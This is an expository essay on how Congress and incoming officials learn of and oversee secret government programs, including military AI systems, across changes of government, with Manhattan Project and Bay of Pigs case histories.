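# Oversight of Secret Government AI Programs When Governments Change

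## How secret programs are overseen, and what changes with a government

Governments develop, test and use some artificial intelligence in secret, mostly for intelligence and war. Presidents and their appointees, legislators, and official auditors and inspectors oversee that work from outside the programs. In the United States these people change often. Voters elect the House of Representatives every two years and may choose a new president every four, and agency heads also change between elections. The programs continue through these changes, and most of the officers, civil servants and contractors who run them stay.

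A president, an agency head or a committee chair can take office without knowing which secret AI programs exist. The most sensitive programs are compartmented, meaning that people can see them only if they are on an access list, whatever their clearance. Newcomers learn of such a program when someone on the list tells them about it. A committee chair who has never heard of a program cannot ask for its file. A new secretary of defense can order a complete inventory, but has to trust the people who compile it.

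### What the public knows

The best-known military AI program is only partly secret. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software pick out objects in drone video. Its descendant, Palantir's Maven Smart System, merges intelligence and other data for commanders and helps them choose targets faster. According to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited it with helping the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In March the deputy secretary of defense ordered officials to make it a program of record, a formal acquisition program with its own place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. This helps oversight because members of Congress can then find it by name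 in the budget each year.

However, Harper also reported that the Pentagon has asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a set of data centers that the government would own and contractors would run. The Pentagon made the request because it cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centers. If Congress agrees, more of the training will happen where outsiders cannot observe it.

Far less is public about Sentient, a system of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites. The encyclopedia article *Sentient (intelligence analysis system)* describes it as using AI to analyze satellite intelligence, and lists its budget and number of employees as classified. The agency talks freely about its use of AI in general, but such statements reveal very little about any one system. *NRO deputy* (Mesch, 2025) reported a strategy to adopt AI across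 all the agency's missions, and the director promised more of it in a May 2026 speech (NRO, 2026).

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI at the time, on its classified networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some accounts, such as *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026), list seven because Oracle joined later the same day (Breaking Defense, 2026). Anthropic was absent because of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which hold information up to the secret level, and the tier above. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026)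 noted that it was unclear at the time how the military would use the models.

In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained that the Pentagon had still released no meaningful information about contractual limits on the AI tools and had not told Congress or the public how it used them (Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). Some records on the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI came out in September because the news site The Intercept had sued for them (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

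### Classification and compartments

A model on a secret-level network is classified but not compartmented, and this distinction determines who must be told about it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, classifies information by the harm a leak could do to national security: confidential for damage, secret for serious damage, and top secret for exceptionally grave damage. A person with the right clearance still needs a reason to see a given document. In practice, so many people qualify to see so much material that agencies add compartments to limit access further.

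A special access program (SAP) is a compartmented program with safeguards beyond those for ordinary classified material. SAPs are used mostly for weapons and military technology. Security officers "read in", or formally admit, people one by one. Under the executive order, only a handful of officials, including the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, may create a SAP without special permission from the president. Each agency head must keep an account of the agency's programs and review each one every year. The agency head must also brief the president's national security adviser on any of them, but only "upon request", so a new adviser who doesn't know to ask may not be briefed.

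The Pentagon classifies its special access programs (SAPs) by how much it discloses about them. The government admits that an acknowledged program, such as a new bomber, exists but keeps the details secret. It keeps even the existence of an unacknowledged program secret, and the budget often lists the funding under a vague or misleading label. A waived SAP is an unacknowledged program that the secretary of defense has also exempted from normal reports to Congress. Intelligence agencies have an equivalent system of controlled access programs.

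### Whom officials must tell in Congress

Congress has passed several laws on secret programs, and which one applies depends on who runs the program. The laws differ greatly in how they treat newcomers.

Pentagon SAPs fall under section 119 of title 10, enacted in 1987 during a buildup of secret weapons work. *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires the secretary of defense to report to the defense committees by March 1 each year on every program in the budget, with a short description, the main milestones, the cost so far and the expected cost for years ahead. A separate report, due by February 1, must justify each new program. Under a rule Congress added in 1990, no program may begin until the committees have been notified and 30 days have passed.

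The Pentagon is no longer required to send Congress annual reports on special access programs (SAPs). In 2016 Congress listed many Pentagon reports that would stop being mandatory after December 31, 2021, and a note elsewhere in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* shows that both annual SAP reports are on the list. Congress revised the list repeatedly up to December 2024 but left those two entries unchanged. Section 119 had not been amended since 2001 when the publisher of one online edition of the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* last checked it, in August 2026, so the statute still contains the annual requirement, although the note cancels it. The Pentagon may continue reporting anyway, and the committees that fund the programs can demand the same information along with the budget, but they have to ask for it.

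This matters more for handovers than for everyday oversight. A notice at the start of a program goes only to the members on the committee that year. Members who join later are not entitled to another notice, and the annual report would have told them which programs were already running.

The secretary may also use a waiver, case by case, to leave information out of a report if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give that information, and the reason for the waiver, to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. The statute defines six panels as defense committees: the two armed services committees, the two appropriations committees and the defense subcommittee of each appropriations committee. At most twelve people therefore receive the information. On its face, the waiver does not extend to the notice required before a program starts. Section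 119 does not require an outgoing chair to brief a successor, or the secretary to repeat the briefing when the chair changes. Now that the annual reports have ended, and with them the reports a waiver would apply to, the section could even be read literally to mean that the secretary no longer owes these twelve people a yearly account of waived programs.

Oddly, a lesser tier of secrecy has kept its annual report. "Alternative compensatory control measures" are access lists and code names for material that the Pentagon thinks needs extra protection but not a full SAP. PolicyRisk's *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures* reproduces the rules as they stood before the defense authorization act of December 2025. The rules closely follow section 119, including its waiver, and their report is not on the list of cancelled reports. A clause from 2021 is directly relevant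 to a change of government. It bars the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from cutting off the defense committees' access to any classified program, including SAPs, to which they already had access. This right belongs to the committee, so it remains when members leave, but a committee has to know of a program to assert it.

The rules for controlled access programs help newcomers most. Under 50 U.S. Code section 3091a, *Congressional oversight of controlled access programs*, the director of national intelligence must brief the intelligence committees, the appropriations committees and the four party leaders on every such program at least twice a year, and whenever a committee or leader asks. Each agency head also sends them a yearly list of the compartments in use and those closed during the year. The armed services committees are not among the recipients. An agency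 must give notice before creating a compartment and, since December 2024, before spending money on a new one.

The 2024 amendments also require notice before an agency moves a capability out of a controlled access program, whether to another program's compartment, a SAP or anywhere else. Without that rule, a system could drop off one committee's list and never appear on another's. The rule has exceptions for urgent counterintelligence problems and for moves "necessary to maintain access in the event of an organizational restructuring". New administrations often reorganize agencies, so the second exception is most likely to apply when new officials most need the notice.

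Section 3348 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* covers SAPs in civilian departments and requires yearly reports to party leaders and the relevant committees. Offices outside any of these categories, including the White House, were not covered until 2022, when Congress added section 3348a, *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*. It applies to any similar sensitive program in the government, "including one established at the direction of the President". The office in charge must notify the four party leaders, wait 30 days, brief them before spending anything, and report each February 1. The section allows no waiver. The four leaders are among the busiest people in Congress, and the section does not provide for a committee or anyone else to examine the information they receive.

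Covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad in which the American government intends to hide its role, follows a separate procedure. Under section 3093 of title 50, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must first sign a finding, a written authorization stating that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The finding must then go to both intelligence committees before the operation begins.

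The president may limit that notice to eight people in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". This group, known as the Gang of Eight, consists of the four party leaders and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president can also delay all notice, but must later inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

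Briefings of this kind have varied in how much they convey. The Congressional Research Service (2019) repeats observers' accounts that notifications in an earlier period were oral, often cursory, and limited to the senior members and one or two staff. In 2010 Congress required more documentation. When the president restricts access to a finding, all members of the intelligence committees must now be told that it exists and given a general description. Within 180 days, the president must either give all of them access to the finding or explain again to the eight, in writing, why it remains restricted. The president must also keep a dated record of which members received the finding. The section sets no expiry date for a finding, so an authorization can outlast the president who signed it.

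| Kind of program | Who hears in Congress | What someone who arrives later can expect by law |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon SAP | Armed services and appropriations committees; waived details go only to their senior members | Notice of planned changes in classification; no compulsory annual report since 2021 |
| Controlled access program | Intelligence and appropriations committees, four party leaders | Briefings twice a year and an annual list of compartments |
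| Program no other law covers | Four party leaders | An annual report |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Current information; if restricted, a general description for committee members and renewed reasons for the eight |

None of this gives the intelligence committees a veto. The U.S. Code explicitly does not require their approval to start an intelligence activity. Their influence comes through funding, since an agency may not spend money on an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds. To block funding, a few informed members have to persuade colleagues who may not know what the vote is about.

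These sections do not mention AI, and software does not fit neatly into their categories. When an agency buys a language model under an ordinary contract and runs it on a secret-level network, the purchase alone does not create a SAP, compartment or covert action, so it triggers none of the special notices. The intelligence committees still have a general right to current information on intelligence activities. Inside a compartment, the notice covers the compartment, not the model. A covert action that changes significantly requires a new notice, but neither section 119 nor section 3091a has a matching rule. An agency could replace a modest image classifier with a frontier model under the same program name, and the original notice would still satisfy the law.

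### The watchdogs

Three kinds of official watchdog can look inside secret programs, none of them without limits, and none has the power to stop one.

An inspector general works inside an agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general may examine special access programs (SAPs). But the secretary of defense can block an inquiry that touches operational plans, intelligence or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security, and must then explain the decision to Congress. The CIA director and the director of national intelligence have similar powers over their own inspectors general. A president who wants to remove an inspector general must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without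 doing so. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the officials.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, has a broad right to the records of executive agencies, and its cleared staff have audited SAPs. Its access to intelligence records is more limited. It cannot sue for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and the intelligence agencies' own 2011 directive generally keeps it from reviewing collection operations and analysis. The GAO can therefore audit a system like Maven, but probably not Sentient. The GAO's head serves a 15-year term, so the office changes less with elections than the other watchdogs do.

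The Information Security Oversight Office, a small unit of the National Archives, checks whether agencies follow the classification rules. The 2009 executive order gives its director a right of access to special access programs (SAPs). An agency head can limit that access to the director and one other employee of the office, or to the director alone if the program is extraordinarily sensitive. The office does not assess whether a targeting model works or picks the wrong targets.

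### What turns over

When the White House changes party, around 4,000 political appointees leave. They include nearly everyone with authority over secret programs as a whole: the secretary and deputy secretary of defense, the director of national intelligence, the head of the CIA, the national security adviser and much of the adviser's staff. Program managers, security officers and contractors stay. Agency files stay too, but White House files go to the National Archives under the law on presidential records. The president keeps the dated record of which legislators received a covert action finding, so that record may be among the files that go there.

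The next new Congress convenes in January 2027, without a new president. Every House seat and about a third of Senate seats will have been up for election, and each chamber will assign its committee seats again. Committees lose less experience than one might expect when the majority changes, because the senior minority member often becomes the chair. They lose it when members retire, are defeated or move to other committees, and House rules add to the loss by limiting most members of the House intelligence committee to four Congresses out of any six. Party leaders who take office in January 2027 should receive the report on otherwise uncovered programs by February 1, but new chairs of the armed services committees have no such date.

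An agency head can also leave in the middle of a term, and this kind of change draws the least attention. Handovers after a presidential election have briefing books, designated staff and a statute behind them. There is no such support when the president dismisses a secretary of defense mid-term, and the successor, who may be serving in an acting role, takes over the power to waive reports on programs they have not yet heard about.

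Continuity of oversight means that incoming officials and legislators learn that a secret program exists, can see its records, and can change or stop it. It does not mean that policy stays the same, and the two can come apart in either direction. A president who studies an inherited AI targeting program and cancels it in the first week has broken with the old policy while oversight worked as it should. If the program runs on for two years because nobody mentioned it, policy has been perfectly continuous and oversight has failed. Elections are supposed to allow the first kind of break. Four questions help to tell the cases apart:

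- Which incoming officials learned of the program, when, and from whom? A briefing that comes after the first big decision is worth much less than one before it.
- Which legislators learned of it, and what could they do with the knowledge?
- Which records survived, and who held them?
- Who could stop the program, in practice as well as on paper?

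## The Manhattan Project and President Truman, 1942 to 1946

The Manhattan Project, the Army's secret program to build an atomic bomb, began in 1942 under Franklin Roosevelt and delivered its first weapons under Harry Truman. No law at the time specified who had to be told about such a program, so Roosevelt decided. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project from September 1942, wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that Roosevelt had personally ordered extraordinary secrecy and had approved telling only a few members of Congress.

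Roosevelt at first included his vice president, Henry Wallace, who heard about the research in July 1941, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018). Wallace then sat on the small group that set policy, with Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Truman did not join that group when he became vice president in January 1945. Edward Stettinius, who had become secretary of state a few weeks earlier, learned about the project in general terms soon after taking office, presumably because it was negotiating for foreign uranium. Roosevelt, who was visibly ill, did not arrange for Truman to be told.

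Truman had already come across the project as a senator. From 1941 he chaired a special committee investigating the defense program, and in June 1943 the committee began asking about land the Army was acquiring near Pasco, Washington, for the Hanford Engineer Works, which would make plutonium. An Energy Department history published by OSTI, the department's technical information office, recounts that Groves had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigations. Stimson telephoned on June 17, and Truman agreed on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) recalled that the committee also once decided to visit Pasco and that the War Department refused. Although the committee's purpose was to catch waste at sites like Hanford, which covered some 430,000 acres, it relied on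 a cabinet officer's word and did not investigate this one.

### Hiding the money

At first the project used money the War Department already had. For fiscal year 1945 it needed new appropriations, and officials hid the requests in other parts of the Army's budget. Most of the money came from two budget lines, one for Army engineering and one called "Expediting Production". In 1944 Congress unknowingly authorized $800 million for the project, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) quotes Groves's later total of about $2.3 billion allocated, of which the project had spent $2.191 billion by the end of 1946.

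The project spent so much that it needed protectors in Congress. In February 1944 Stimson, Marshall and Bush met Speaker Sam Rayburn and the House majority and minority leaders, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. Groves, whose account Pry reproduces, described a thorough briefing in which Stimson covered spending, future needs and the construction schedule, Marshall explained how the bomb fitted into war plans, and Bush described the science and what the weapon might do. The three congressional leaders approved without reservation.

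They also agreed that the War Department would tell Rayburn in advance how it had inserted each request in the bill, and that he would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Four senators were briefed separately later in the year: the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the two senior members of the military appropriations subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

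That made seven legislators from both parties, an early version of the Gang of Eight. Some later accounts name other people. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* quotes the scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who wrote in 1961 that the chairs of the appropriations and military affairs committees had handled the hidden requests as an informal joint committee. Groves's list is better evidence because he drew it up in April 1945 for the secretary of war and the president.

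The seven members knew what the money was for, but everything they knew about the program came from the people running it. Their role was to head off questions from other members. Bush later wrote that Congress put billions into the bomb because its leaders trusted Stimson.

Members of Congress who didn't know the secret grew restless, because the project employed 120,000 workers and was hard to overlook. In early 1944 Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House military appropriations subcommittee, insisted on visiting to check stories of waste, but Patterson talked him out of it. In February 1945 Patterson asked another House subcommittee to let him move more War Department money into Expediting Production. He told the subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, but declined to answer several other questions.

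On February 24, Patterson and Groves went to see Engel and two members of that subcommittee, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them he did not know the nature of the project himself. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what public money was buying and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

The next day Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel rough figures for land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy him "for the time being". He also suggested letting two senators and two representatives tour the main sites. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (1965), Groves recalled spending a long afternoon with Stimson drafting a letter to Engel, who was threatening to give a speech about waste unless he could see Oak Ridge, the uranium works in Tennessee. A few House appropriators, including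 Engel, finally toured Oak Ridge in May 1945. Engel had no legal claim to the information, but he could vote on the project's funding and criticize it on the House floor.

### The briefing of April 25, 1945

Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945. Truman, the new president, had never had a briefing on the bomb, although the Republican leader in the House had known about it for more than a year. Stimson mentioned the project to Truman shortly after Truman took office, but did not press the matter because of the strain the president was under. On April 24, Stimson wrote to ask for a talk as soon as possible on "a highly secret matter" (Stimson, 1945, *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*). They met the next day.

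Truman could not have learned much from Roosevelt's papers. Roosevelt had received his reports on the project by hand, and messengers had returned them to Groves, who kept the only set. Truman therefore depended on Stimson and Groves, two of the people most committed to the program, for the facts and the documents.

Stimson brought Truman a three-page memorandum, *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945), which focused on the long term. He expected the country to have "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history" within four months, and wrote that one such bomb could destroy a city. He warned that the United States would not keep its monopoly, that smaller nations might one day build such bombs in secret, and that controlling them would take more intrusive inspections than anyone had contemplated. He proposed a committee to recommend what the executive and Congress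 should do once full secrecy ended, but did not ask Truman whether to use the bomb.

Groves's 23-page report dealt with the program itself. Each bomb would have the force of 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. The first, a gun-type design that Groves thought needed no full-scale test, would be ready about August 1. The project would test a second design, which used implosion, in July and hoped to drop one implosion bomb every ten days from late August. "The target is and was always expected to be Japan," Groves wrote. The first members of a specially trained air group were about to leave for their overseas base. Groves also described commitments Truman had inherited, including a secret agreement made at Quebec in 1943 that barred the United States from using the bomb against another country without British consent.

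In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that the meeting lasted at most 45 minutes and finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing so much new material in that time. Groves remembered Truman interrupting to complain that he didn't like to read papers. To Groves's relief, Truman showed no concern about the cost.

The first bomb fell on Hiroshima 103 days after Truman's briefing. Officials made many of the decisions about the bombing before the briefing or without the president. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) collects the records. Commanders had chosen the Pacific island of Tinian as the base in February. Two days after the briefing, officers and scientists held their first meeting on targets. By early June, a committee under Stimson had settled on an attack without warning, ideally on a war plant closely surrounded by workers'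 houses. The strike order of July 25 covered the first bomb and any later ones, which were to be dropped as soon as the project had them ready. Groves said in the 1960s that people wrongly imagined there was a formal document in which the president ordered the bombing.

### How much Truman knew and decided

Historians disagree about how much Truman had left to decide. In Burr's summary, Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue that he made a real decision, choosing between kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used. Robert Norris describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans.

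Wellerstein goes further and argues that Truman misunderstood the plan. On July 25 Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein told Will Thomas of the American Institute of Physics that this entry made him doubt that anyone had briefed the president in detail. He also thinks it is unclear whether Truman expected two bombs within days of each other. The journal is good but not conclusive evidence, because a president might soften his description of the target even in private.

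Accounts also differ on what Truman knew before he became president. According to the Energy Department's history, he did not realize in 1943 that he had come across the bomb project. But that July he wrote to Lewis Schwellenbach, a former Senate colleague, that he had heard the Pasco land was for a plant connected with a secret weapon and a terrific explosion. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History offers a middle position, that he knew nothing of the project's intricacies. That seems right. What he had heard in 1943 about a powerful secret weapon did not include the schedule, the target or the agreement with Britain, and it gave him no part in any of them.

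Truman eventually took control of the atomic bombing, though he had held the power to do so since becoming president on April 12. On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that the next bomb would be ready sooner than expected. Marshall replied that no one was to release it over Japan without the president's express authority, and Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop.

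### What secrecy protected

The secrecy had a serious purpose. Physicists had begun censoring their own work in 1939 for fear of a German bomb, and a public fight over the cost of Oak Ridge might have helped Germany work out what the Americans were doing. Pry concludes that secrecy kept the project hidden from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union. Groves had reported Soviet spying on the project since early 1943. The spies helped the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949. Pry adds that the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that the government published in August 1945, also helped.

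The most damaging leaks came from scientists inside the program, such as Klaus Fuchs at the Los Alamos laboratory. These leaks are a fair argument for keeping the bomb out of open debate during the war, but they hardly justify keeping it from the vice president, who would have been one more person among the many who already knew.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress began work on a permanent arrangement for atomic energy within weeks of Hiroshima. The War Department drafted a bill that gave the military a large role, and Senator Brien McMahon, a Democrat from Connecticut, countered with a bill for civilian control. McMahon's bill became the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to run the program and a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. The committee had nine members from each chamber,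 with no more than five from the same party. The act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

In 1944, seven legislators had learned only what Roosevelt allowed them to learn, but now a committee had the right to be informed. It could hire its own experts and averaged about 20 staff when most committees were limited to ten. Elections also disrupted the committee little. Few members left, because they could serve without limit and did not have to give up another committee seat to join. When the Republicans took Congress in 1947, McMahon lost the chair but stayed on the committee, and he became chair again in 1949. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat who joined in 1946, was chairing the committee in 1961.

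The act did not deal with the problem Truman had faced, because it did not require anyone to brief the vice president. Congress made the vice president a member of the National Security Council in 1949.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was fairly passive until late 1949, then became one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. In 1954 Congress also required the Defense Department to inform the committee about its atomic work, and ordered every other agency to supply any atomic information the committee requested. When Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, withheld some of his advice to President Eisenhower, the committee fought him for years, and in 1958 Strauss declined another term. His successor, John McCone, had to assure the committee about how he would run the commission before he could be confirmed.

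One observer credited the committee with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from admirals who opposed it, and with most of the civilian nuclear power program. Its members believed in atomic energy, and Green and Rosenthal called this "positive sense of mission" the essence of the committee. The committee had the information to be a tough critic of the atomic energy program, but it usually promoted the program instead. Senator Stuart Symington, who joined in 1971, said he was shocked by how close the committee was to the commission and the Pentagon, and by the influence that Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had within it.

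The rest of Congress still knew little. Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but didn't learn how many atomic weapons the military had, or where they were, until he joined the Joint Committee. According to a 1974 White House file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, many members felt poorly informed about nuclear weapons despite the committee's many unclassified reports.

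By 1974 the public was worried about reactor safety, and critics argued that the Atomic Energy Commission could not both promote nuclear power and regulate it. Congress split up the commission that year, and other committees took over parts of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's work. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Many House Democrats wanted to slow nuclear development and give more weight to concerns about public health and the spread of nuclear weapons. In August 1977 both chambers voted to abolish the committee, and the president approved the law on September 20.

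Congress was careful about the handover this time. Under the U.S. Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* provisions, the committee's files go to the panels that took over its subjects, with copies where more than one panel has a claim. The secretary of energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must keep those panels "fully and currently informed". The House and Senate used the same words when they set up their intelligence committees in the 1970s. In 2004 the Congressional Research Service asked whether the phrase still had the same force, since the Joint Committee's power had come as much from its members and circumstances as from its legal rights.

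## Two operations handed to a new president: the Bay of Pigs and Stuxnet

John F. Kennedy and Barack Obama each learned before taking office about a secret operation they would inherit, an advantage Truman did not have. Kennedy inherited a CIA plan to overthrow Fidel Castro, which failed at the Bay of Pigs within three months of his inauguration. Obama inherited and expanded a campaign of computer sabotage against Iran's nuclear program. Both presidents got most of their information about these operations from the people running them.

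### A guerrilla plan becomes an invasion

On March 17, 1960, President Eisenhower approved a CIA program against Castro. It had four parts: a political organization of Cuban exiles, propaganda, a network of agents inside Cuba, and a small force that would train abroad and slip into Cuba to organize resistance groups. The CIA expected to spend $4.4 million. The agency's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, later noted in *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (1961) that the government never issued another policy paper on the project.

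The guerrilla plan went badly. The project usually had only one boat, and after its first air drop, in September, Castro's forces captured and executed an agent. Castro was also receiving large shipments of Soviet-bloc arms. CIA planners had been writing about an "invasion" since the summer, although no policy body had approved one. On November 4, four days before the presidential election, the branch running the project formally changed course and began recruiting a much larger exile force to train as conventional soldiers.

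Later that month CIA director Allen Dulles and Richard Bissell, who ran the agency's clandestine operations, briefed President-elect Kennedy in "general terms", according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*. At the end of November the CIA took Eisenhower a revised plan to land 650 to 700 heavily armed men after air strikes and send in only 80 by parachute as guerrillas. Eisenhower told the agency orally to go ahead with all speed, but the landing was set for after he left office. Kirkpatrick concluded that Eisenhower was in effect telling the CIA to keep preparing until someone else decided.

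The transition slowed decisions about the operation while preparations continued. Kirkpatrick wrote that the CIA "was driving forward without knowing precisely where it was going." In January the agency asked the Special Group, the committee of senior officials that approved covert operations, to settle several questions, including whether American contract pilots could fly over Cuba and whether the exiles' planes could strike at full strength before the landing. The agency won approval only for a base in Nicaragua. On January 13 officials turned down a leaflet drop because the administration was about to change. The exile force kept growing and reached 644 men by January 28.

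On January 19, the day before the inauguration, Eisenhower advised Kennedy to continue the effort and speed it up. Kennedy's first formal briefing as president, on January 28, was largely oral. He let preparations continue without authorizing a landing, and asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to analyze the military plan.

In a paper of February 17, the CIA put Kennedy under time pressure by warning that within about six months Castro would be too strong for the exiles to overthrow on their own. The plan Eisenhower had approved eleven months earlier centered on small guerrilla groups. In the same paper, the CIA dismissed such groups as unworkable and recommended a surprise landing instead.

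### What the Joint Chiefs said, and who was left out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Evaluation of the Cuban Plan*, completed in early February, gave the operation "a fair chance of ultimate success". The Chiefs thought the landing would probably work, but that lasting success would take a sizable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. Without either, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. The air strikes could fail if Castro had jets. The exile infantry had not practiced landing from the sea, and only 18 of the 826 men in the brigade had logistics jobs.

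The Joint Chiefs also warned that they were judging the troops from second- and third-hand reports. Their staff had learned about the force at a briefing on January 31. The Chiefs recommended sending a team of officers to inspect the force, and officers visited the training camp in Guatemala later in February.

After that the plan changed. The Chiefs had evaluated a landing near the town of Trinidad, close to the Escambray Mountains. In March the State Department objected on political grounds, and the CIA looked for a quieter landing that could pass for the work of Cuban guerrillas. It also needed an airfield on the beachhead so that the exiles' planes could appear to fly from Cuban soil. The planners moved the landing to the Zapata Peninsula, around the Bay of Pigs, which had a suitable airfield but was mostly swamp. Members of the Joint Chiefs later told another inquiry, probably the one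 led by General Maxwell Taylor, that they had heard the final plan only orally. They had assumed that the brigade would have full air support and that, if it lost, it would retreat to the mountains, but those were near Trinidad, the site the planners had abandoned.

Inside the CIA, people with relevant experience had little part in the review. The chief of operations for the clandestine services received at least two warnings that the project was in dangerous hands but declined to get involved. The agency's three senior advisory staffs let the project's managers more or less ignore them, and its Project Review Committee never examined the plan. Dulles got his military advice from officers assigned to the project, who were busy building the invasion force.

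Kennedy heard some dissent from outside the program. Senator William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger both argued against the landing. Neither had military staff who could test the CIA's claims.

### The landing

Kennedy kept the right to call off the invasion until noon on April 16. Shortly after noon Bissell checked with the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. Kennedy had given no order to turn back, which counted as approval, so Bissell told the force to proceed.

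That evening Kennedy canceled the next morning's air strikes on Castro's remaining planes unless there were overriding reasons to go ahead. Secretary of State Dean Rusk passed this on to Bissell and General Charles Cabell, the deputy director of the CIA, and offered to let them telephone the president. The project's chiefs had warned Bissell that evening that canceling the strikes would be disastrous, but he and Cabell declined to call. Kirkpatrick thought Kennedy might never have clearly understood how much the landing depended on control of the air, because nobody had left him a written plan that said so.

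About 1,500 exiles landed on April 17. Castro's aircraft, including jets, sank a supply ship and drove off others. The brigade ran out of ammunition and was beaten two days after the landing.

By then the operation was very hard to stop. The CIA branch behind it had grown from 40 people to 588, and the cost had passed $46 million. Kirkpatrick wrote that the operation "had surged far ahead of policy". The exiles were restless, Guatemala wanted them gone, and the rainy season was approaching. Newspapers had been reporting the preparations for months, so canceling would have embarrassed the government.

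### Two inquiries and a rebuttal

Kennedy appointed Taylor to lead the main inquiry, and Dulles asked Kirkpatrick for an internal one, according to a CIA history of the episode. Taylor's committee consisted of Taylor, the president's brother Robert, Dulles, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, who had reviewed the plan as one of the Joint Chiefs.

The committee reported in June 1961 that the immediate cause of defeat was a shortage of ammunition, which resulted from losing control of the air. It also concluded that by about November 1960 the government should have recognized that it could no longer keep the operation covert, and should have reconsidered or abandoned it. Kennedy was elected that month but did not yet have any authority, and Eisenhower was about to leave office. The committee criticized the Joint Chiefs for going along with the Zapata plan and so leading others to think they approved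 of it.

Kirkpatrick and his staff interviewed about 125 CIA employees, and he blamed the agency. He thought its officials never had outsiders assess the project objectively, didn't tell Kennedy that success had become doubtful, and didn't admit that the operation was no longer secret and had grown too big for the CIA. He said they should also have written down each new version of the plan, left copies with the president and his advisers, and asked for written approval. Kirkpatrick deliberately didn't judge anyone outside the CIA, so we can't tell from his survey how much of the blame belonged to Kennedy or the Joint Chiefs.

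In *An Analysis of the Cuban Operation*, Bissell replied in January 1962 that the invasion failed because of policy decisions in Washington. To keep the American role deniable, officials had insisted on obsolete aircraft and ruled out American crews and bases. Kennedy had then canceled the last strike. Bissell rejected the charge that only the operation's own people had judged its prospects, since the president had asked the Joint Chiefs for an independent opinion. He granted that the views of people deeply involved had probably counted for too much, but did not see how to add skeptics "without simply adding to the confusion". He also doubted that better paperwork would have led to wiser decisions.

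Bissell had a good case about the air strikes. But the Joint Chiefs were a weaker check than he suggested, because their fullest assessment covered a different landing site and troops they had not yet seen. He also underrated how much a written plan would have helped Kennedy, who had been in office for twelve weeks. It would have shown him how far the operation had moved from the one Eisenhower approved, and which parts were essential.

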